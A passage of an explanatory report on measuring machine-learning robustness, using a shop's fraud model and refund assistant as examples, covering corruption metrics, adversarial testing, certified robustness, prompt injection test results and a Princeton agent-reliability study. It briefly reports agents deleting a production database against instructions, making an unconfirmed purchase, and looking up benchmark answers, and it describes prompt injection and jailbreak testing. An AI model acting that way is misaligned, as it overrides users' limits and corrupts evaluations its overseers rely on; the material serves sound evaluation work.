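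The result also depends on which metric is used. If the shop's recall on all fraud fell from 90% to 20%, the ratio for recall would be 0.22, but accuracy would only fall from 99.45% to 99.10%, a ratio of 0.996. *Data Curation Matters* (2025) supplements accuracy with macro F1, which combines precision and recall for each class and gives every class the same weight. Because precision depends on how common fraud is, the shop would need the same share of fraud in both runs to compare F1 scores.

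### Mean corruption error

Hendrycks and Dietterich wanted to combine results for many kinds of damage, some of which are much harder to handle than others. They divided a model's errors by those of a reference model, AlexNet, an older image classifier. For one kind of corruption c, the corruption error is

CE(c) = (E₁ + E₂ + E₃ + E₄ + E₅) / (R₁ + R₂ + R₃ + R₄ + R₅)

where E is the error rate of the tested model at each severity level and R that of the reference model. The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of CE over all 15 kinds, usually written as a percentage. Lower is better, and AlexNet scores 100%.

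A model can get a good mCE just by making fewer errors everywhere. The relative version subtracts each model's ordinary error rate from its error rate at every severity level, so that it counts only the extra errors. The shop could apply both to missing account ages, with its previous model as the reference:

| Share of orders without account age | 0% | 5% | 10% | 20% | 40% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
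| Frauds missed by the previous model | 20% | 21% | 22% | 24% | 28% | 36% |
| Frauds missed by the current model | 10% | 11% | 12% | 14% | 18% | 26% |

The error rates at levels from 5% to 80% add up to 81 for the current model and 131 for the previous one, so the corruption error is 0.62. The extra errors add up to 31 for both models, so the relative corruption error is 1. The current model catches more fraud at every level, but it depends just as much on the account age.

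Hendrycks and Dietterich found a similar pattern in image models. ResNet-50, a later network than AlexNet, had an ordinary error rate of 23.9%, compared with AlexNet's 43.5%. Its mean corruption error (mCE), which is scaled so that AlexNet scores 100%, was 76.7%. But relative mCE, which measures how much error rises when images are corrupted, showed almost no improvement from AlexNet to the ResNet models.

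The average depends on which kinds of damage testers include. *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks* (2021) warns that when models robust to one corruption also tend to be robust to another, including both in a test can give a single weakness too much weight. If the shop tested missing, outdated and wrongly converted account ages along with one fault in the delivery address, three quarters of its average would come from account age faults.

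### Worst-group accuracy

Averages can hide a failing slice under stress just as they do in ordinary use. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy in the slice where the model does worst:

worst-group accuracy = min(a₁, a₂, …, aₘ)

where a₁ to aₘ are the accuracies in m groups that the testers have defined. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, made the measure prominent with a test called Waterbirds. They pasted photographs of birds onto new backgrounds, so that most waterbirds appeared over water and most landbirds over land. A model trained in the usual way was right in 97.3% of test cases on average but only 60.0% in its worst group. Only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures showed a waterbird on land, so a model could do well in training by looking at the background.

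The measure is also useful as a training target. Sagawa and colleagues trained models to reduce the error in the worst group and stopped training before the models fitted the training pictures perfectly. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose to 86.0%, while average accuracy was 93.2%. The shop would accept a similar trade-off if missing a whole type of fraud cost it more than a few extra errors spread across all types.

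When recall is estimated separately for many slices of data, the lowest estimate tends to be too low. If the shop splits its 5,000 monthly frauds into 50 slices of 100 and the true recall is 90% in every slice, the worst slice will typically have a measured recall of about 83% by chance. The shop should confirm a bad result on new cases before acting on it.

Worst-group accuracy also covers only the groups that testers know about, with their current makeup. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the mix of bird species within the smallest Waterbirds group. The worst-group accuracy of one method that scored well on the original data fell by about 34.7%. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) tested models on data from several sources while changing how the correct answers were distributed among the sources. Worst-group accuracy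 on ordinary data did not reliably predict worst-group accuracy after the change, though this comparison used five training runs.

### Effective robustness

More accurate models often do better under shift as well, so a good result under stress may be due only to higher ordinary accuracy. Taori and colleagues separated the two with a measure they called effective robustness:

ρ = accuracy under shift − β(ordinary accuracy)

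Here β is the accuracy under shift expected of a model given its ordinary accuracy. It is estimated from a line fitted to the two accuracies of 78 standard models, plotted against each other on axes rescaled to stretch differences near 0% and 100%. A model on the line has an effective robustness of 0.

Suppose the line predicts 78% accuracy under stress for a model with 95% ordinary accuracy, and 70% for one with 90%. Model A from the earlier table then has an effective robustness of 76 − 78 = −2 points, and model B has 75 − 70 = +5 points. B's developers may have found a technique worth copying, but A is still the better model to use because it is more accurate both on ordinary data and under stress.

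Taori and colleagues therefore added relative robustness, which is a model's accuracy under shift with a technique minus its accuracy under shift without it. Both figures should be positive. In a test on near-identical video frames, some image models trained to resist small hostile alterations scored an average of 6.7 points above the line. But the ResNet-50 models among them had an average relative robustness of −8.5 points, which means they were less accurate, on average, than the same network without that training.

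The only technique that helped with several natural shifts was training on larger and more varied data, and its effects were small and uneven. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) describes CLIP models, which learn from pictures and their captions and are far above the line. More training data of the same kind does not raise effective robustness on the natural shifts the paper covers. For the shop, another million orders from its current customers would probably help less than a smaller number from elsewhere.

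A company with two or three candidate models cannot fit a reliable line, so effective robustness is mainly a research measure. Readers also need to check how a paper defines the term, because *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* uses it for the plain robustness ratio. The two measures can rank models differently when the models' ordinary accuracies differ.

### Does ordinary accuracy predict accuracy under shift?

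In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found that ordinary accuracy correlated strongly with accuracy under shift for photographs and for images from satellites and wildlife cameras, across different types of model and amounts of training. The correlation was weaker for some synthetic corruptions and for tissue samples from different hospitals, so a company cannot always pick the model with the highest ordinary accuracy and skip comparing models under shift.

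Later work by Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, showed that higher ordinary accuracy can go with lower accuracy under shift in real data, so choosing by ordinary accuracy misses the models that do best under shift. One cause is a shortcut, also called a spurious correlation, which works in the training data but not elsewhere. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* gives the example of a model that learns to call any animal on green grass a cow. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that wrong answers in the training data, together with irrelevant inputs, can be enough to make the correlation between ordinary and shifted accuracy negative. The shop's records contain such errors because it files unreported frauds as good orders.

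Two papers from 2025 argue that the usual test sets make the relation look more dependable than it is. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) works out the conditions under which a shift reliably reveals whether a model relies on shortcuts. Under those conditions, the two accuracies should not have a strong positive correlation. Most current test sets show one, which suggests that the shortcuts still work in them.

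In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 1,800 models to detect abnormalities in chest X-rays from several hospital systems and tested them on images from another. Across all the new images, the correlation between the models' accuracy on images from the training hospitals and their accuracy on the new images was 0.86. The researchers then used an algorithm to search for a subset of the new images with the lowest possible correlation, and checked it on models not used in the search. In a subset of 55,000 images, 77% of the total, the correlation was −0.60. Randomly chosen subsets kept the positive correlation, and the images that models most often got wrong showed almost none, so difficult images alone do not explain the negative correlation.

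The algorithm selected these images because the better models did badly on them, so the result shows that a large failing subset exists, but not that any hospital would receive only those patients. In a set of drawings and photographs of objects, the negative correlation held for only about 6% of the images. The paper also acknowledges a rival view that a pattern is not spurious if it still helps on average in new data. This disagreement is partly about what matters to the user. A shop concerned with total losses can accept a pattern that works on average, but a hospital has to care about the patients for whom it fails.

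Evidence from 2026 is mixed on whether performance on ordinary data predicts performance on shifted data. Loza and colleagues found that tabular models that did better on ordinary data also tended to do better on shifted data. But the ranking could change among models with similar scores on ordinary data. On the loan data, the two models with the highest scores under shift had only moderate scores on ordinary data. *Understanding and Mitigating Representation Drift of Code Models under Software Distribution Shifts* (2026) found that a shift in program structure cut accuracy by 13% to 16% on one dataset and raised it by 1% to 2% on another, and that no model was best everywhere. *Layer by layer, module by module* (2026) compared image classifiers built on different layers of the same network. The final layer was always best on ordinary data, but intermediate layers held up better under shift,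 so a developer who chose by ordinary accuracy would choose a less robust classifier.

Ordinary accuracy is thus a reasonable way to discard weak models but a poor way to choose between good ones. It is least dependable under concept drift, when the model that learned the old pattern best may make the most errors.

### What a held-out fraud type cannot foresee

The shop's 20% recall on account takeovers does not predict its recall on the next new type of fraud. Leaving out each known type in turn would give a range, perhaps from 20% to 85%, which is more informative than a single result. A future type could still fall below that range, because the test can include only types the shop managed to recognise. Frauds that nobody reported are not in its records.

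The system can also retain knowledge of the omitted type after its examples are removed. If the shop's developers once added "days since the last password change" as an input to catch account takeovers, a model trained without takeovers still receives that input. A truly new type of fraud may leave no trace in the data the shop collects, so the test is likely to overestimate how well the model would detect it.

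Even so, such tests reveal weaknesses that ordinary ones miss. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) tested programs that detect malicious instructions to language models by leaving out one whole dataset at a time. A detector built on the language model Llama-3.1-8B did 8.4 points worse than in the usual test. Seven standard remedies changed the results by −1.75 to +0.7 points, so none closed the gap. A company that finds a low ratio may therefore have no quick way to raise it, and may have to limit the damage in other ways, such as having staff handle unfamiliar orders.

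The test also does not measure how likely a new fraud is or how fast it would spread. The 400 takeovers are a fixed set of past orders, whereas real thieves would change their methods once the shop began to block them.

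## Measuring resistance to deliberate attack

Once thieves notice which orders the shop blocks, they place different ones. Overall recall is therefore a poor measure of resistance to attack, because it depends on the mix of fraud, which the thieves choose. If every thief switched to the new type of fraud, recall would fall to 20% without any change in the model.

Random testing can also miss weaknesses that an attacker could find. If one in 10,000 variations of a blocked order would get through, a tester who tries 1,000 at random will probably miss them, but a thief can search for them deliberately.

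### Describing the attacker

Any figure for resistance refers to a particular attacker. A claim that a model withstands 99% of attacks could be about bored teenagers or about a gang with a copy of the model. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that a reliability claim is meaningful only with a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions (including hostile ones) and documented evidence. For an attack test, the description should cover four things:

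- the goal, such as getting any fraudulent order approved, or one worth more than $1,000;
- the attacker's knowledge, which might be only whether an order passed, or might include the model's score or the model itself;
- the budget in money, time, computing power and stolen cards;
- the number of tries before the shop closes the account or the thief gives up.

Attackers can partly substitute knowledge of a system for repeated tries, and vice versa. A thief who sees the score can tell whether a small change to the order helped, and so needs fewer tries than one who sees only "approved" or "declined".

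### Accuracy under attack

Accuracy under attack is the share of cases that a model still gets right when an attacker may alter each case within a set limit. Let f(x) be the model's answer for case x, y the correct answer, δ a change to the case and ε the limit on its size. The case counts as correct only if

f(x + δ) = y for every allowed δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The model fails a case if even one allowed change makes its answer wrong. In image research, the limit on changes is usually so small that a person would see the same picture. The shop's limit has to reflect what a thief can do. A thief can change the purchase amount by 20% and order at another hour, but can't change which country issued the stolen card.

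Suppose the shop tests the model on 1,000 frauds, and it catches 900 when they are unaltered. After random changes within the limit, it catches 880. A program that searches for the most harmful permitted change finds one that evades detection for 540 of the 900, so the model catches 360. Recall is 88% under random changes and 36% under attack, although the limit was the same in both runs.

The 36% is an upper bound, because no program can try every permitted change. A better search might get some of the remaining 360 frauds past the model, so a high score may only mean that the testers searched badly.

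The attack success rate is the share of attempts that reach the attacker's goal. Here it is 60% if the shop counts only the 900 frauds that the model originally caught, and 64% if it also counts the 100 that passed unchanged. Anyone reporting the rate should state which frauds it includes.

### Repeated tries and the attacker's costs

If each try succeeds with probability p and the tries are independent, the probability of at least one success in k tries is

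1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

For a 1% success rate and 100 tries, this is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

| Success rate per try | 10 tries | 100 tries | 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Real attack attempts are seldom independent. Suppose attackers never succeed in half of all situations and succeed in 2% of attempts in the other half. The average is still 1% per attempt, but at least one of 100 attempts succeeds in only 43% of situations, compared with the 63% that independence would predict. But an attacker who learns from each failure can succeed more often than independence would predict.

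Tests of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a language model reads, show how inaccurate the formula can be. VentureBeat reports that when Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, operated a computer through the screen, a single try succeeded 17.8% of the time. If tries were independent, at least one in 200 would almost certainly succeed, but the measured figure was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Testers therefore have to measure success over many tries directly.

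Attacker cost expresses the same information in money. If tries are independent and each succeeds with probability p, an attacker needs 1/p tries per success on average. Suppose a thief pays $5 for a stolen card number on each try and can resell the goods for $60. At a 10% success rate, each success costs $50 and the thief makes a profit, but at 5% it costs $100 and the thief loses money. The thief breaks even at about 8.3%, so the shop could aim for a success rate below that without having to stop every attack. But if the thief finds a kind of order that always passes, the next success costs only $5.

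### Certified robustness

A search for harmful changes can show that a model is weak but not that it is safe. Certified robustness is a mathematical guarantee that no change up to a certain size will alter the model's answer. A common way to get one is randomized smoothing:

1. Make many copies of a case and add random noise to every input of each copy. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.
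2. Let the model classify all the copies.
3. Use the most common answer.

Cohen and colleagues proved in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) that the answer stays the same for every change smaller than the radius

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Here p_A is the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common answer, p_B is the probability that it gets the second most common, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. With only two possible answers, p_B is 1 − p_A and the formula becomes R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p_A). If σ is 0.5 and the model classes 90% of the copies as fraud, then R = 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64.

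The noisy copies form a cloud around the order, and changing the order moves the whole cloud. The hardest case to defend is a flat boundary between "fraud" and "good" that is perpendicular to the direction of movement. With 90% of the cloud on the fraud side, the boundary is 1.28 standard deviations from the centre. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, so the vote ties only when the attacker has moved the centre by 1.28 × 0.5 = 0.64. Cohen and colleagues also proved that no larger radius can be guaranteed from the probabilities alone.

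The radius is a straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Suppose the shop scales its inputs so that a typical variation is 1. The guarantee then covers a change of 0.4 in each of two inputs, which is a distance of 0.57, but not a change of 0.5 in each, which is a distance of 0.71.

In practice, nobody knows p_A exactly. *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers* (2021) describes the usual procedure, which estimates a lower bound for p_A from a sample at a chosen confidence level. If the model classifies 900 of 1,000 copies as fraud, the bound at 99.9% confidence is about 0.87, and the radius shrinks from 0.64 to 0.56.

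The guarantee means that the model's answer will not change, but that answer may have been wrong from the start. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test cases that the model gets right and whose radius is at least a given size. This is a lower bound on accuracy under attack, so the true value lies between it and the accuracy measured by searching for successful attacks on the same smoothed model.

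The form of the noise also restricts the guarantee. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) notes that ordinary Gaussian noise certifies only a ball, with the same distance in every direction, though researchers have extended the method to other shapes. A thief can make changes that fall outside the ball. Doubling the amount of an order may take no extra effort, and a change of delivery country has no natural distance at all. The certificate also does not cover an attacker who tampers with the training data. The overview cites several papers that found an inherent trade-off between accuracy and robustness in smoothed models.

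### Prompt injection tests of current models

Language models rarely come with certificates of this kind, so developers measure how often attacks succeed. An assistant that reads customers' emails and issues refunds for the shop would be an obvious target because anyone can email it. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1, which reports on tests done before the model's release in September 2026, gives unusually detailed figures.

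One test uses a fixed collection of 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios. The security company Gray Swan built it with the British and American government AI institutes and several developers. Gray Swan took the attacks from public competitions, selecting ones that worked against many models. Within 15 tries, attackers succeeded 1.0% of the time against Fable 5.1. The best result for another developer's model was 9.2%, for Gemini 3.7 Flash, and most others were between 24% and 53%. Anthropic's models ran with their general blocking filters but without specific protection against prompt injection. The other developers' models may have had extra safeguards, so the comparison is not entirely like for like.

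For coding tasks, Gray Swan also trained attack programs on 40 scenarios and then ran them on the same 40, with 200 attempts at each. Anthropic repeated these tests with probes, which inspect what a tool returns before the model acts on it.

| Attack success rate | Fable 5.1 | Opus 5 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed collection, within 15 tries | 1.0% | 4.8% | 6.5% |
| Earlier trained attacker, per try | 9.26% | 2.68% | 9.70% |
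| Stronger trained attacker, per try | 56.87% | 90.93% | 86.87% |
| Stronger trained attacker with probes, per try | 12.80% | 18.21% | 34.09% |

Fable 5.1 looks better than Opus 5 in the first and third rows but worse in the second, so a buyer who saw only one row could pick either model. The fixed collection also includes tasks other than coding, but the second and third rows rank the models differently even though they use the same coding scenarios.

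The success rate per try can also make a safeguard look more effective than it is against an attacker who needs only one success. Against the stronger attacker, the probes cut this rate for Fable 5.1 by more than three quarters, but the number of scenarios in which at least one of the 200 tries succeeded fell only from 38 to 36 out of 40. When the model operated a computer through the screen, 2 of 2,800 tries succeeded, a rate of 0.07%, but those two successes were in different scenarios, out of 14 in total.

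Anthropic considers the coding test highly permissive, because real attackers risk detection with every try and usually can't practise on the target. That is a fair reason not to read 57% as a forecast. But an attacker doesn't have to try the same target repeatedly. Anthropic points out that someone can send the same email to a thousand inboxes, and if it works against the model, it may work in most of them.

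Nearly all of Fable 5.1's weakness in coding came from another safeguard. When a filter flags a request as a cybersecurity danger, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers it instead. In the test with the stronger attacker, Opus 4.8 handled about 64% of requests, including every one in which an attack succeeded. Fable 5.1 answered 2,826 requests itself without a successful attack. Testing Fable 5.1 alone would have missed this weakness in the combined system that customers use.

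The best results came from a browser test whose attacks professional testers had developed against an older model, Opus 4.7. Across 110 scenarios with 10 tries each, 2.64% of tries succeeded against Fable 5.1 without safeguards, and none succeeded with Anthropic's strongest safeguards. By the rule of three, no successes in 110 scenarios is consistent with a failure rate of up to 2.7% of scenarios. The attackers also did not adapt to the safeguards.

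OpenAI publishes the results of its own attack tests. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports the August 2026 results for three versions of GPT-5.6. Direct attacks, in which users try to override the model's higher-priority instructions, succeeded about 0.05% of the time against the Sol version. Indirect attacks, hidden in emails, webpages or files, succeeded between 2.94% and 3.77% of the time. OpenAI updated its safety results in October in *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026). Citing that update, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct attacks and 97.13% of indirect ones.

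OpenAI's 2.87% success rate for indirect attacks can't be compared directly with Fable 5.1's 1.0%, which allows 15 tries. If OpenAI's rate applied to each of 15 independent tries, an attacker would have a 35% chance of succeeding at least once. The attacks and tasks also differ, so the figures don't show which model is safer. TechRepublic adds that OpenAI's percentages are not the probability of a real breach, which would also depend on how often attackers try and what the system is allowed to do.

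Developers choose which results to emphasise. According to *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the Norwegian research centre Simula, Anthropic reported that those models were less effective at blocking prompt injection but gave the finding little prominence beneath a reassuring headline. Simula found comparable declines in OpenAI's documents for GPT-5.5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports that the model matched or outperformed Opus 5 on every prompt injection test.

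### Why fixed attack collections overstate security

A fixed test set contains attacks that worked on earlier models. Developers can train new models to resist them, and may do so unintentionally if the attacks are public. Attackers move on to other methods, so the measured success rate falls faster than the real danger.

The Italian research institute AI4I (2026) compared the two kinds of test for jailbreaks, which are attempts by users to make a model produce forbidden content. Attacks from fixed templates succeeded at most 0.2% of the time, in about 50,000 attempts against each model. Almost all confirmed jailbreaks came from attacks in which a second model rewrote its request after each refusal, and these usually succeeded after one or two revisions. A company that ran only the fixed attacks would have underestimated its model's vulnerability, despite the large sample.

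Published defences have the same problem. Anthropic's warning about fixed tests refers to *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), in which Nasr and colleagues designed new attacks against 12 defences. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of the defences, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

Updating a collection of attacks can also change a model's score. In July 2026, Opus 5 had an attack success rate of 2.0% over 15 tries on Gray Swan's test, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. By September the rate was 4.8%. Anthropic's results by then covered nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks, but they also included answers from fallback models, so the new attacks may explain only part of the rise.

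Trained attackers can go out of date as well. OpenAI built an automated attacker, GPT-Red, because its latest models had reached the ceiling of common robustness tests. GPT-Red could still break earlier models easily, and OpenAI then used it to train GPT-5.6. The 0.05% rate for direct attacks was also measured with GPT-Red, so it partly reflects how well GPT-5.6 learned to resist the attacker it trained against. An outside team using other methods might succeed more often.

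### What surveys of companies show

Surveys have mostly asked companies about their worries and defences, which is only indirect evidence of whether they measure resistance. For *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020), Kumar and colleagues interviewed 28 organisations about how they protected their machine learning systems, and 25 said they lacked the right tools. The average company was probably no better prepared, because the sample had no startups and many security-conscious organisations, and 18 of the 28 had more than 1,000 employees.

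For *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues surveyed 139 practitioners. Their prior knowledge of machine learning security influenced how the practitioners perceived the threat. The number of defences at an organisation depended on whether it had been exposed to threats or expected to become a target. That may be a sensible way to spend money, but a company that doesn't test its system or look for attacks will find few, and may conclude that it is not a target.

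*Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026), a later comparison of practitioners with specialists, cites earlier studies of practitioners, including "I Never Thought About Securing My Machine Learning Systems". The quotation in that title is one person's view, but it fits what Kumar and colleagues heard.

Counting incidents is no substitute for testing. Coker (2026) reports in *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* that in August 2026 the security organisation OWASP again ranked prompt injection as the greatest risk for applications built on language models, although there had been few known incidents. The low count could mean that attackers prefer easier methods, or that victims do not notice the attacks. It does little to predict what would happen if attackers became more interested.

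The shop could start with a small test in which two testers, knowing only what an ordinary customer knows, get 200 tries to have a fraudulent order approved. It would mark the test orders and never ship them. If every try fails and the tries are roughly independent, the testers' true success rate could still be as high as 1.5%. At that rate, a thief with the same skills and 100 tries would have a 78% chance of succeeding at least once. The shop would also have to repeat the test whenever it changed the model or the software around it because, as Pan and colleagues point out, evidence from the old configuration may no longer be valid.

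## Measuring the reliability of language models and agents

The shop's fraud model always gives the same order the same score, but the assistant that reads customers' emails and issues refunds runs on a language model, so it may grant a request on Monday and refuse an identical one on Tuesday. Language models usually pick each word at random from the likely candidates. Developers can turn this randomness off by setting the "temperature" to zero, but some variation remains because rounding in the calculation varies slightly with things such as how busy the server is.

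The assistant also takes actions, so it can refund the wrong amount, cancel someone else's order or reveal someone's address. A success rate counts each of these as one failure, the same as a formatting mistake. Rabanser and colleagues mention two cases from 2025. Replit's coding assistant deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it, and OpenAI's Operator bought something without waiting for the user to confirm.

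Suppose the shop tries two assistants on 100 refund requests, and both succeed in 80% of runs. Assistant A always fails on the same 20 requests, which all involve gift cards. Assistant B has an 80% chance of success on every request, and its runs are independent.

| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 80% | 80% |
| Chance of at least one success in five runs | 80% | 99.97% |
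| Chance of five successes in five runs | 80% | 33% |

Consider a shop with two customer service agents. Agent A fails only on gift card requests, while agent B has a 20% chance of failing on any request. If B handles the same request five times, the chance that it succeeds at least once is 1 − 0.2⁵, or about 99.97%, and the chance that it succeeds every time is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. Researchers call these measures pass@k and pass^k, where k is the number of runs. Pass@k suits a programmer who can check several attempts and keep the best one. Pass^k suits customer service, where each customer gets only one attempt, because it gives the chance that k customers with the same request all receive the correct answer. The shop can make A usable by sending gift card requests to its staff, but it can't do the same for B because it can't predict which requests will fail.

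### The Princeton study

Rabanser and colleagues, who work at Princeton University, tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used two sets of tasks:

- GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning. An answer counts only if it matches the reference answer.
- τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service. The agent talks to a simulated customer and changes bookings in a database, and it succeeds only if the database ends up in the right state.

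The researchers used 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench because the other 24 had errors. Princeton's *Benchmark* page for τ-bench lists errors such as wrong answer keys and tasks that required the agent to cancel flights against the airline's policy.

Each agent attempted each task five times, at temperature zero where the model allowed it. The researchers then repeated the tasks with reworded instructions, with faults in the tools and with changed data formats. They also asked each agent how confident it was in its work.

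The researchers ran everything on the test software that Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) built in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*. Kapoor's team caught some agents looking up benchmark answers online. The study's public dashboard, Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, describes three leaks that the researchers have since closed. Agents could open a file containing the correct answer, see the benchmark's name in file paths, and visit websites hosting copies of GAIA. Such leaks raise accuracy, and probably consistency too, since a copied answer is the same every time.

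### Consistency over repeated runs

Let p be the share of runs in which an agent succeeds at one task. The variance of the result is p(1 − p), which is largest, at 0.25, when the agent succeeds half the time. Outcome consistency is 1 minus the variance as a share of this maximum:

1 − p(1 − p) / 0.25 = (2p − 1)²

An agent that succeeds in 4 of 5 runs of a task scores (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36, and one that succeeds in 3 of 5 scores 0.04. The overall score is the average over all tasks.

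An agent that fails every time also has an outcome consistency of 1, so the measure is useful only alongside accuracy. If an agent's overall accuracy is a, its outcome consistency cannot be lower than (2a − 1)², so a very weak agent automatically scores fairly high. On GAIA, Claude 3 Haiku, the oldest model in the study, was right 12.9% of the time and had an outcome consistency of 0.84, according to Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA. GPT-5.5 was right 62.8% of the time but scored 0.60, so a buyer who compared only consistency would choose the less accurate model.

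GPT-5.5's score of 0.60 is still poor. An agent would get that score if one run in five disagreed with the rest on about 60% of the tasks. Averaged over both benchmarks, outcome consistency ranged from 0.55 to 0.87 among the 15 models. *New Paper*, a blog post by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan about an earlier draft, gave figures of 30% to 75%. Those came from a formula that gave a task zero if any run disagreed. Four readers spotted the mistake, and the researchers corrected it.

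The corrected formula has a smaller bias in the other direction. With five runs per task, an agent that succeeds at random half the time averages 0.20, because its runs sometimes agree by chance. Assistant B would average about 0.49, although its true value is 0.36. The Princeton team defends the formula as a description of the runs that took place. The shop wants to know about future runs, so it should use more than five runs per task.

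Two further measures compare the steps an agent took in its successful runs. One measures how similar the mix of actions was between runs, and the other how similar the sequence was. Suppose the assistant looks up the order, checks the refund policy and pays the refund in one run, but checks the policy before looking up the order in another. The mix of actions is identical, so it scores 1. Turning one three-step sequence into the other takes two edits, so the sequence scores 1 − 2/3, or 0.33. All 15 models scored higher on the mix of actions than on the sequence.

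The last measure, resource consistency, covers cost, time and the number of tool calls. The score is e⁻ᵛ, where v is the average, across these three quantities, of the standard deviation divided by the mean. If the standard deviations are typically 20% of the means, the score is 0.82. The overall consistency score weights outcomes, steps and resources equally.

Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that large models can solve a task in more ways and so vary more between runs. Small models also fail more often, and failing a task on every run counts as consistency, which may explain part of the result.

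### Calibration and discrimination

An agent that makes mistakes is easier to use if it can tell when it is likely to be wrong. After each task, the researchers had the agent review its own work and rate its confidence from 0 to 100. They chose this method because customers of commercial models usually cannot see the internal probabilities that other methods require.

To measure calibration, they sorted the tasks into ten groups by stated confidence and compared average confidence with actual accuracy in each group:

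calibration = 1 − Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

where n_b is the number of tasks in group b and N is the total. Discrimination is the ROC AUC from the Booking.com study, applied to confidence: how often a success had a higher rating than a failure. Ties count half, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. A third measure combines both. It is based on the Brier score, the average squared gap between the confidence c and the result y, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure:

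predictability = 1 − average of (c − y)²

Suppose two more assistants each handle 80 of 100 requests correctly. Assistant C reports 80% confidence on every request. Assistant D reports 95% on the requests it handles correctly and 30% on the rest.

| | Assistant C | Assistant D |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Discrimination | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Predictability | 0.84 | 0.98 |

C is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings don't help the shop's staff choose which refunds to check. With D, they could find every error by checking the 20 refunds with low ratings.

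Calibration has improved a great deal in recent models. Discrimination has generally risen on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models do worse than older ones. Gemini 3.5 Flash had the highest accuracy on GAIA (79.2%) but the lowest discrimination (0.57).

An agent that always gives its overall accuracy, a, as its confidence rating would have a predictability score of 1 − a(1 − a), which provides a simple baseline. Claude 3 Haiku succeeded in 20.5% of its τ-bench runs, so a constant rating of 20.5% would have scored 0.84. It scored 0.38 because it gave high confidence ratings to work that was mostly wrong. GPT-5.5 scored 0.84, the same as a constant rating would have. Its ratings were less overconfident than Claude 3 Haiku's, but by this measure they were hardly more useful than giving its average accuracy every time. Its discrimination of 0.72 makes the ratings somewhat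 more useful for setting priorities, since staff could start with the refunds it rated lowest.

The agents in the study gave their ratings after they had finished. A low rating given after a payment has gone out helps only if the shop can hold or reverse the payment. Pan and colleagues argue that it should count as a success when an agent notices a gap in its reasoning and hands the case to a person. The success rates on GAIA and τ-bench don't count such a handover as a success unless the task calls for one.

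### Faults, new formats and rephrased instructions

The study measured robustness with three robustness ratios, each capped at 1, and averaged them for the overall robustness score.

In the fault test, software placed between the agent and its tools disrupts each call with a probability of 0.2. About 90% of the faults are timeouts, server errors, rate-limit errors and failed connections, and the rest are incomplete, garbled or empty responses. On GAIA, 14 of the 15 models kept at least 95% of their ordinary success rate. GPT-5.2 kept only 62%, although the same faults did not lower its success rate on τ-bench.

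These high scores are weaker evidence than they seem. In the paper's pseudocode, the software that causes a fault also retries the call up to three times, with recovery chances of 30%, 50% and 70%. All three retries fail with a probability of 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.105, so the agent sees an error in only about 2% of its calls. An agent that makes ten calls per task would encounter at least one error in about 19% of its tasks. A team that runs its own fault test should count the faults that reach the agent.

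The format test changes the appearance of data but not its meaning. For example, a departure time of 14:00:00 becomes 2:00 PM, and field names change. On GAIA, the ratios were between 0.91 and 1.00. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test larger disruptions, such as a database migration or a new version of a tool's interface.

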